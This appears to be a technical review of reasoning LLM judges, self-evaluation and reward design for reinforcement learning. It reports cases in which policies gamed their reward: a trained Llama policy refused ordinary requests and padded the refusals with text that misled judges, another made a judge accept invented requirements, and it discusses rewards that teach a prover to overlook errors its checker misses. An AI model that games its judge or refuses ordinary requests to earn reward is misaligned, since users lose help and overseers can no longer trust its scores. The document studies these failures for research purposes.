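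Some weak judges remain unreliable on some tasks even when they reason first. With reasoning, the 0.6-billion-parameter model improved from 52% to 70% on mathematics and code, but it still scored only 47% on hard chat and 48% on safety. Guessing would give 50%. The rubric didn't help this model with safety either.

Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes could alter the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts. When they swapped the order of the responses, 83% of verdicts stayed the same without reasoning and 91% with it. When they had another model pad out the worse response, 74% stayed the same without reasoning and 83% with it. These gains matter for training because a preference for long answers pushes the policy in the same direction on many questions. But on hard chat, telling the judge that a response came from a named model or a human expert changed slightly more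 verdicts with reasoning than without.

### Choosing between similar answers

In training, the judge chooses between answers from a single policy, which tend to be alike. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SAGE that includes this situation. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version the answers come from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and its *instability* is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts conflict.

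Thirteen models first judged with a prompt that asked for an explanation before the verdict. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that forbade any explanation. On the easy version, ten of the thirteen became less stable. The hard version gave a mixed picture:

| Judge | Instability with explanation | Instability without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.415 | 0.550 |
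| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.464 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.467 | 0.349 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation most, while some top models do as well or better without it. The largest losses from removing it were among weaker models, but not all weaker models lost much. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least stable judges, improved without the explanation, and the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably changed little because it reasons internally even when told not to give an explanation.

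A judge can also be stable without being accurate. One that always chose the longer answer, or called every pair a tie, would be perfectly stable. Across the thirteen models, less stable judges made more errors on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but this doesn't guarantee that a prompt that makes one judge more stable also makes it more accurate.

Judges were unstable partly because they changed their criteria from one pair to the next. For the same question, a judge might reward brevity in one comparison and detail in another. Having the judge write a rubric for the question and use it for every pair reduced instability by 16.1%. gpt-oss-120b, a model with adjustable reasoning, also became somewhat more stable as its reasoning setting went from low to high. A developer whose judge already reasons can therefore try a fixed rubric before making it reason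 for longer.

### Where longer reasoning adds little or does harm

Zhang and colleagues compared the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks of response pairs. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and code. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and in some cases it lowered accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy without extended reasoning | Accuracy with it | Cost with it |
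|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 times |

The non-reasoning judges in this comparison still wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so the results show the gain from long reasoning over a short explanation. The gain over an immediate verdict could be larger.

Zhang and colleagues' figures for the computation that reasoning requires are much higher than those Jayarao and colleagues measured for similar models, probably because the two teams counted different things. Zhang and colleagues counted only the *tokens* (words or parts of words) that the judge wrote. Jayarao and colleagues counted all computation, including reading the question and both responses, which takes the same amount with or without reasoning.

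Zhang and colleagues identify two situations in which reasoning is not worthwhile. One is when the better response is obvious. For example, when one response attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, the judge chose correctly both with and without reasoning.

In the other, reasoning brings in irrelevant considerations. In a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork, the reasoning judge criticised the better response for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, and chose the worse response. But it also misidentified the correct option, so missing knowledge may have caused the error as much as irrelevant criteria did. The judge without extended reasoning was right partly by luck, since it credited the better response for being detailed and for settling on one option.

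Reasoning corrects some verdicts and spoils others, so using it selectively can be more accurate than always using it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the text of each comparison whether reasoning was worth the extra computation. They tested this with two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one of them trained to reason. Always using the reasoning model gave 79.9% accuracy and took 4.1 times the baseline computation, while the selective method gave 80.4% and took 2.5 times the baseline.

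The judge could not decide for itself when to reason. When the researchers asked Qwen3 models whether they needed to reason about a comparison, the models answered yes more than 99% of the time. The network trained to make this decision needed 40,000 comparisons with known winners, so many developers will find it more practical to switch reasoning on or off by subject.

### When the judge reads the policy's reasoning

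If a policy reasons before it answers, the judge could be shown the reasoning as well as the answer. This seems sensible, because the judge could then look for the faulty step. For example, if the reasoning goes from seven pens at 3 dollars each straight to a total of 21 dollars, a careful judge can see that the policy forgot the discount.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, with 500 questions from each. The judges saw either the final answer alone or the answer together with the policy's reasoning. They replied only "certain" or "uncertain" and wrote no reasoning of their own. On Natural Questions, the trivia set, the results work out as follows:

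| Policy | Judge | FPR, answer only | FPR, with policy's reasoning | J, answer only | J, with policy's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% | 87% | 0.77 | 0.09 |
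| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The small Qwen judge accepted far more wrong answers once it saw the reasoning behind them. Stronger judges accepted Qwen's reasoning less readily, and DeepSeek became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude rejected more wrong answers but also began to reject many right ones, so its J fell. Its accuracy still rose from 76% to 84% because only 23% of the answers were right.

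Reasoning from DeepSeek misled every judge that Tu and colleagues tried on it, including the strong ones. When DeepSeek judged its own answers and could see its own reasoning, its verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Another model decided which answers matched the reference, so some of the gold labels may be wrong. But the labels were the same with and without the reasoning, so label errors are unlikely to explain such a large change.

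In mathematics, showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer can raise its accuracy while making it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge of its own answers rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning, but its J fell from 0.36 to 0.13. The policy was right 94% of the time, so a judge that accepted almost everything scored well. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's FPR from 34% to 87% and GPT-4o's from 1% to 9%. Llama 3.1 8B, which could barely tell right from wrong without the reasoning, was an exception, and its J rose from 0.06 to 0.27.

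Tu and colleagues think reasoning misleads judges because it can stay coherent after an early mistake. In one of their examples, the policy linked a song to the wrong album and then built a plausible story about who appeared in its video. To test the effect of fluency, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the policy's reasoning. This can't change whether an answer is right, but the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted fell from 91% to 61%, and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%. The same statements had less effect at the end. The judges were therefore responding partly to how smoothly the text read.

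In strict self-evaluation, a model judges its answer in the same conversation, so it can still see its earlier reasoning. When Qwen3-8B judged its answers right after writing them, it accepted 49% of the wrong ones. It accepted the same share in a separate conversation that included the reasoning, but 42% when that conversation showed only the answers. The model seems to be misled by the reasoning itself rather than by knowing that the answer is its own.

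If the reward is only for a correct final answer, a developer should therefore hide the policy's reasoning from the judge by default, and show it only if doing so raises J on a labelled sample. If the reward also depends on sound working, as in a proof, the judge has to read the working, and the developer needs gold labels for both the working and the answer. A judge that reasons for itself, or writes its own answer first, may be harder to mislead, but Tu and colleagues did not test this.

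### When to pay for reasoning

A developer can compare the cost of reasoning with the faster training it buys. By the equation of Rad and colleagues, the speed of training is proportional to J when errors are random and the judge accepts about the same share of answers. Let *f* be the judge's share of the total training cost without reasoning, and let *c* be how many times more the judge costs with reasoning. Reasoning then pays for itself in speed if

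J with reasoning / J without reasoning > 1 + *f* × (*c* − 1)

Suppose judging takes a quarter of the training compute. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, reasoning multiplies J by about 2.9 on hard chat, where the threshold is 1.22, so it is clearly worthwhile. In mathematics and code, it multiplies J by 1.7, against a threshold of 1.36. On ordinary chat, J rises by only 2%, which is too little to justify the extra compute. If reasoning made judging take six times as much compute, the threshold would be 2.25, and only the gain on hard chat would exceed it.

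These figures come from benchmark pairs, so a developer should replace them with values of J measured on the policy's own answers. A higher J can improve final accuracy as well as speed. If reasoning removes an error that the judge makes on many questions, it can be worth using even when J hardly changes.

As a starting point, developers should have the judge reason before its verdict on mathematics, code, logic and close comparisons. For safety and other matters of policy, a written rubric is likely to help more than reasoning. For questions of fact, the judge needs a reference answer or a source to check, and extra reasoning is a poor substitute.

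### Reasoning that only defends a first impression

A judge may settle on a verdict first and then write reasons for it, in which case the reasoning uses extra compute without improving accuracy. To detect this, a developer can collect an immediate verdict and a verdict after reasoning on the same labelled answers, then count how many wrong verdicts the reasoning corrects and how many right ones it spoils. Suppose the immediate verdict was wrong on 30 answers out of 100. If reasoning corrects 15 of those and spoils 3 verdicts that were right, it is improving the judge's accuracy. If it corrects 2 and spoils 2, it is probably only justifying the first verdict. On hard chat, reasoning corrected at least 47% of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's errors.

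The prompt should also ask for the verdict after the reasoning, because a judge that has already named a winner seems to rarely reconsider. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that judges sometimes open with the letter of one response and then reason their way to the other, but on at most 5.5% of pairs. Some agreement between the first and final verdicts is expected, since many first verdicts are right.

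A common way to measure a judge's immediate verdict is to read off which letter the model is most likely to produce first, without letting it write anything. This can mislead when the judge wouldn't naturally begin with a verdict. Villuri and colleagues found that three Qwen3 judges didn't do so on 12% to 49% of pairs. Across all the judges they tested, there were 924 such pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the immediate verdict changed on 90% of these pairs, so it mostly reflected which response came first. Verdicts read after the judge had finished writing changed on 47.5%. A developer who wants to compare a judge's first choice with its final one should therefore check how often the judge starts with a verdict.

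Another test is to add a label that should make no difference. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured a response when its label dated it to 2025 rather than 1950, or attributed it to an expert rather than a language model. If swapping the labels changes the verdict but the judge's written reasons never mention them, those reasons don't describe how the judge decided.

Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it helps. Bai and colleagues had their model criticise its own responses before revising them. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revised responses were still generally less harmful than the originals. For the largest models, revisions made without written criticism were almost as good.

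## What happens when a model is trained against a reasoning judge

Reasoning makes judges more accurate on fixed test sets, but a judge that does well on the test can still fail in training once the policy finds errors that the test set didn't contain. This happened in a large experiment with reasoning judges. A project on mathematical proofs had better results, but its judge needed expert grading, a second judge to check its work, and repeated retraining.

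### Judges with similar scores on a fixed test

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that give a score immediately. To give all the judges the same target, the researchers chose one strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the *gold judge* and treated its scores as true. It used a scale of 0 to 9 to score about 164,000 responses to a wide range of user requests.

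The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned only the scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores (*distillation*). They were then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell with the square of the difference between their score and the gold judge's. This last stage mostly taught them to finish their reasoning and give a score in the right format.

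On a fixed test of 738 examples, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge about equally well. The researchers measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The best-documented non-reasoning judge, with 14 billion parameters, reached 0.88. The reasoning judges reached 0.86 with 4 billion parameters and 0.89 with 8 billion. A developer with only these figures might well have chosen the non-reasoning judge, which generates almost no text and takes much less compute to run.

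The judges then provided the rewards for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO on about 117,000 new requests and lasted up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge periodically scored each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out requests.

### How training separated them

The policies trained against non-reasoning judges hacked the reward. Most of them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

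The policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got nearly the maximum score from their own judges, but their scores from the gold judge kept rising too. The gold judge rated policies trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge far higher than those trained against the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, even though the smaller judge had agreed with the gold judge slightly less on the fixed test.

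The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. The Llama policy's scores rose because it had started refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as a good response. The researchers found this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected.

The gold judge didn't catch this, even though its instructions already included rules against manipulative responses, which had appeared in preliminary runs. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target the new behaviour, without success.

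Other strong judges had the same weakness. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%. This policy had also learned to mislead the judge, for example by getting GPT-4.1 to treat invented requirements as part of the user's request. The two Qwen policies scored lower, which the researchers attributed to differences between the base models.

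Both kinds of judge therefore led to reward hacking. The gold judge detected it in the policies trained with non-reasoning judges but missed it in at least some of the policies trained with reasoning judges. A developer relying on the gold judge and the benchmark would have concluded that training those policies had gone very well.

### The role of distillation and effort

Liu and colleagues varied how they built the judges to see which features mattered. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on the fixed test, and how the gold judge rated the policies trained against each one.

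| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Gold judge's rating of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 0.86 | Reward hacking, as without reasoning |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 0.80 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 0.86 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
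| 4B, distilled, high effort | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |

Three of the judges had an agreement of 0.86 but produced quite different results. The judge with the highest agreement was a non-reasoning judge that received a rubric written by the gold judge for each request, and the policies trained against it still hacked the reward.

Reasoning judges also had to learn from the gold judge's reasoning, and the reasoning had to be long. On average, the low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens of reasoning, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982. Size mattered too, since policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked higher than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart, but then got worse.

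Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of the reasoning process can be critical for training a judge. The results also fit a less favourable explanation. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably learns its weaknesses too, so a response that misleads one will often mislead the other. A judge that learned to reason without distillation has different weaknesses, and the gold judge detects when a policy exploits them. The experiment can't rule this out because its main measure of quality was the gold judge's own score. Human grades for all the policies would help distinguish the two explanations.

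### What carries over to self-evaluation

This experiment did not test self-evaluation, because the judge and the policy were different models. The judges were Qwen models that did not change while the policies trained, and the policy that most clearly misled the gold judge was a Llama model.

The main risk is still that any policy rewarded for a judge's approval can learn to produce outputs the judge wrongly accepts. Even a judge much more capable than the policy isn't safe, since an 8-billion-parameter policy misled a 120-billion-parameter model. A judge that is a copy of the policy doesn't have that advantage in capability.

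The better results may not carry over to strict self-evaluation, because distillation depended on the reasoning of a stronger model, which the developer wouldn't have. The closest condition to self-evaluation was a Qwen3 reasoning judge with no fine-tuning, and the policies trained against it improved very little. In self-evaluation the judge may also change during training, which made the damage much worse in the safety experiment of Zhu and colleagues.

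The timing of the failure matters for any kind of judge. Wilson and colleagues trained with majority vote for 26 steps, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained with a calibrated judge for 100, and Zhang trained with leaky tests for 400. Runs that short would probably miss a strategy that takes 700 steps or more to develop. Longer tests take a lot of computation, though. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges needed as many machines as the policies did, and a full run took about 120 hours. Judges that compared pairs of responses made training about six times slower still.

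### Training a checker for mathematical proofs

A project by the Chinese company DeepSeek went better. Proofs can't be graded with an answer key, and a model can reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious errors. They set out to train a checker to find faults without a reference solution, and then train a prover against it.

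The researchers began with 17,503 competition problems that required proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then graded a random sample on a three-level scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The paper's description of the method doesn't give the number of proofs graded.

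The checker read a problem and a proof, listed any faults, and gave one of the same three scores. Its reward was

1 − |checker's score − expert's score|

provided that it used the required format. For a proof that the expert had scored 0, the checker earned 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and nothing for a score of 1.

### Checking the faults that the checker reports

Because this reward depended only on the score, a checker could earn it in full even if the faults it listed were not real. Suppose a proof is wrong because it leaves out a case. A checker that gives the proof a 0 but objects to a correct piece of algebra still earns the full reward. A prover that acted on this criticism would change the wrong part of the proof.

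The researchers therefore trained a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, to assess whether the faults the checker reported exist and whether they justify its score. Experts graded a set of the checker's analyses on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these grades the same way the checker had learned to predict grades for proofs. The researchers then multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the checker could lose its whole reward for inventing a fault.

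On held-out proofs, the average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate. However, the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward. Given what Liu and colleagues found, such a rise is weak evidence of better analyses unless people grade some of them too. The result does show that scoring accuracy can stay the same while the reasons behind the scores change a lot, so a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether a judge's criticisms are real.

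### Rewarding a prover for grading itself truthfully

Shao and colleagues then trained a prover, using the checker's score as the reward. They noticed that when the prover wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker could easily find errors. The prover could fix errors that the checker pointed out, but it was less strict than the checker in looking for them.

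They changed the task so that the prover had to write a proof, an analysis of its faults, and a score for it. The reward became

0.76 × checker's score for the proof + 0.24 × (1 − |prover's score − checker's score|) × quality of the analysis

where the quality of the analysis is again a meta-verification score. If the analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

| Checker's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Reward |
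|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that can't solve a problem does better by admitting it than by claiming success. It does better still by fixing the faults it finds before it finishes, because a correct proof scores much higher than a flawed proof with an honest assessment.

The reward measures honesty by agreement with the checker, though, and the checker can be wrong. Suppose the checker misses a fatal error in a proof and scores the proof 1. The prover earns up to 1.00 if it also scores the proof 1, but at most 0.76 if it reports the error and scores the proof 0. The reward therefore trains the prover to overlook any error that the checker can't see. The method makes the prover's self-assessment about as good as the checker's assessment, but can't be expected to make it better.

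### Replacing expert labels with more checking

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the checker needed new training examples with correct labels. Expert grading became slow. The researchers first helped the experts by giving them several of the checker's analyses for each proof, so that they could review reported faults instead of searching for them. This led to an automatic procedure:

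1. The checker analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

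For example, suppose six of eight analyses find nothing wrong with a proof, and the other two report a missing case and score the proof 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both reports and the procedure requires two confirmed reports, the label is 0. A majority vote would have labelled the proof correct. The procedure relies on the idea that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. The researchers write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figure. The risk is greatest when the checker never reports a proof's faults, because the procedure then labels the proof correct and the next version of the checker learns from the wrong label.

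In every round, the researchers trained the checker first and used it as the starting point for the prover. From the second round on, the checker started from a model that combined proving and checking skills. This is much closer to self-evaluation than Liu and colleagues' setup, although the prover's reward still came from a checker trained for that purpose on expert grades.

### How well the prover did

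In the competition tests, the finished prover wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times itself. It then revised the best ones using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

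Because people graded these proofs, the results are much stronger evidence than a high score from another model. They also suggest that the checking worked well, since the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and when a problem was not fully solved, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proof. But the three competitions had only 24 problems in total.

Some of the other results depend on the project's own checker. It rated the prover's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, which is to be expected because the prover was trained to score well with it. The checker also gave higher scores to the proofs that the prover had rated best among its own attempts. This shows that the prover had learned to predict the checker's scores, but not that the scores were right.

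Shao and colleagues didn't compare provers trained with and without the self-grading reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed. They also didn't test why their prover avoided the kind of failure that Liu and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that a fault in a proof is specific, so a second judge can confirm the fault by checking the line in question, whereas the helpfulness of a response is much more open to argument. Another is that the checker kept training on the prover's newest proofs, while Liu and colleagues' judges stayed fixed as the policy learned to mislead them.

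### Self-critique in developers' training pipelines

Some developers now use a model's own critiques as a reward for tasks without answer keys. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes an early version in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the model ranks its own responses by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. Some rubrics express general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

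The model first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with the policy's latest answers to problems that have checkable solutions. Moonshot intended the judge's improvement on mathematics and code to carry over to essays, and it credits the approach with gains in areas from creative writing to complex reasoning. But the finished model's scores reflect the whole training process, so we can't tell from them how much the self-critique added or whether the skill transferred.

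The pipeline also separately checks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. This suggests that Moonshot expected its policy to try to mislead a judge, as the Llama policy did.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the approach to coding, search and other agents. Judges that write out their evaluations assess qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail, in addition to rewards from checkable results. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't specialise in satisfying just one. This is a sensible precaution, but the report presents it as a design choice rather than a tested result.

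In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek went further by using the policy itself as the judge for tasks that are hard to verify, and training it in both roles together with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations, but it reports no measurements to support either claim. DeepSeek built the released model by distilling more than ten specialist models into one, so this training affected it only indirectly.

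The same report describes using self-evaluation to solve problems instead of for training, which is safer. The model writes informal proofs, discards those that fail its own checks, and passes the rest as guidance to an agent that writes formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Wrongly accepting an informal proof wastes some computation but can't make a false result count as proved.

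### When the model writes its own criteria

Some methods also let the policy write the rubric, which gives it another way to raise its reward without improving. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria may write a few that are trivial to satisfy. On the pen question, the criterion "gives a price in dollars" would accept 21 as readily as 19. To discourage this, the method adds a reward for giving both the rubric and the answer in the required format. Another part of the reward depends on how well the answer meets a rubric from an outside collection.

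A good rubric can still fail if the judge applies it badly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes *vacuous credit*, in which a judge gives a high score on a criterion even though the response lacks what the criterion requires. For example, a judge might give full marks for "explains how the discount applies" to an answer that never mentions the discount.

In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one model both writes research reports and evaluates them. The evaluator earns reward for choosing rubrics that lead different reports to agree in their conclusions. Agreement is easy to measure without gold labels, but a rubric that led every report to the same wrong conclusion would earn just as much reward.

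The most useful evidence comes from experiments that measure success independently of the judge. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) describes a training run that rewarded a model only for reasoning that met its own rubrics, not for correct answers. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics still rose. Random rewards can also raise some models' mathematics scores, so a gain like this is most convincing when compared with a run that used random rewards.

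*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) compares self-evaluation directly with an outside judge. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on TextCraft-Synth, a set of crafting tasks in text form, with a new rubric for each subtask. The results were:

| Who wrote the rubrics | Who scored the attempts | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy | 72.26% |
| Kimi, a frontier model | Policy | 71.41% |
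| Kimi | Kimi | 73.10% |
| Policy, trained to write rubrics | Policy | 74.84% |

Without special training, the policy's own judgements worked about as well as Kimi's, with a difference of 0.84 points that was within the variation between runs. After the policy also trained to write rubrics, it scored 1.74 points higher than with Kimi as the judge, and most of the gain was on the hardest tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, so the policy can't have raised them by misleading a judge. But they cover only one kind of task, where a rubric can name concrete steps for the judge to look for.

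## Sampling several judgements and combining them

A judge that samples its words at random can accept an answer on one run and reject it on the next. Running the judge several times and combining its verdicts removes errors that it makes on only a few runs. Errors that it makes on most runs remain, and a majority vote can make them more frequent.

### Scatter and lean

Taking a majority vote over several samples makes the verdict the judge already gives most often even more likely. Suppose the judge accepts the wrong answer of 21 dollars to the pen question in 70% of samples. Its verdicts *scatter*, because 30% of them are rejections, and they also *lean* towards acceptance. A majority vote accepts 21 about 78% of the time with three samples, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. If the judge accepted 21 in only 30% of samples, a vote over nine would accept it about 10% of the time.

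A false-positive rate (FPR) measured with one verdict per answer doesn't distinguish random errors from consistent ones. The judge in the earlier examples has an FPR of 0.30. If it has a 30% chance of accepting an answer each time it judges a wrong one, a majority vote of nine verdicts cuts the FPR to 0.10. If it always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers and always rejects the others, voting leaves the FPR at 0.30. An intermediate judge might accept a quarter of the wrong answers 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. Its FPR is also 0.30. Nine votes lower it to about 0.25, and no number of votes can lower it below 0.25.

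### The effective number of votes

The correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, ρ, measures how much of the error the samples share. The sum of n verdicts has a variance made up of n separate variances and n(n − 1) covariances. If each verdict has variance v, dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of independent verdicts would have the same variance if there were

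effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of them. The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys, where people from one household tend to give similar answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to repeated attempts at the same problem.

The effective number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.1, the limit is ten. The 10th sample then adds about 0.25 of an independent vote, and the 100th adds less than 0.01.

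When all the answers are wrong, ρ for repeated verdicts from one judge is the variance of the acceptance rate across answers, divided by FPR × (1 − FPR). It is 0 for the judge that has a 30% chance of accepting each wrong answer, 1 for the judge that never changes its verdict, and 0.57 for the intermediate judge. Nine samples from the intermediate judge are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes, and taking more samples cannot raise this above 1.75.

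Bay and Yearick distinguish this limit from a second one, which applies to voting. A vote settles on the most common outcome, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of cases in which the most common outcome is right. In the other cases, more samples make the wrong outcome more likely to win.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models decide whether summaries were consistent with the articles they summarised. Each model judged every summary three times with the same prompt. The researchers measured agreement between runs by Krippendorff's alpha, and accuracy as the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries:

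| Judge | Agreement between runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

J is twice this kind of accuracy minus 1, so the vote raised J by 0.02 to 0.05. That is a small gain for three times as many verdicts, and the most stable judge gained the least.

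Turning sampling off makes a judge give the same answer every time, but it didn't improve accuracy, which was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in a single sampled run. That difference is within the normal variation between runs. Turning sampling off also rules out voting over repeated judgements, which would have added 1.4 to 3.0 points.

The judges were less stable when they compared two conversations. Qwen3-32B gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

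Most of the instability comes from a minority of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. The median pair had a rate of about 5%, but 28% of pairs had rates above 20%. The order of the two responses varied at random, so some of these differences reflect a preference for whichever response came first.

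Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely next word each time, doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on a commercial cloud service. Their verdicts changed at rates ranging from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A likely cause is that servers process requests in batches, which can change how numbers are rounded, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

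Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts across repeated runs on Arena-Hard, but the rate was about 40% on comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. Its ranking of the top models was the same in every run because the noise averaged out over hundreds of questions. In training, the judge compares answers from a single policy, so close comparisons are probably more common than on a benchmark that compares different models.

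### Average or majority

An average can preserve a difference between answers that a majority vote would hide. Suppose the judge accepts a right answer in 90% of samples and a wrong answer to the same question in 70%. The chances of each outcome are:

| Reward | Right answer scores higher | Tie | Wrong answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| Majority of nine | 10% | 90% | under 1% |
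| Average of nine | 79% | 14% | 8% |

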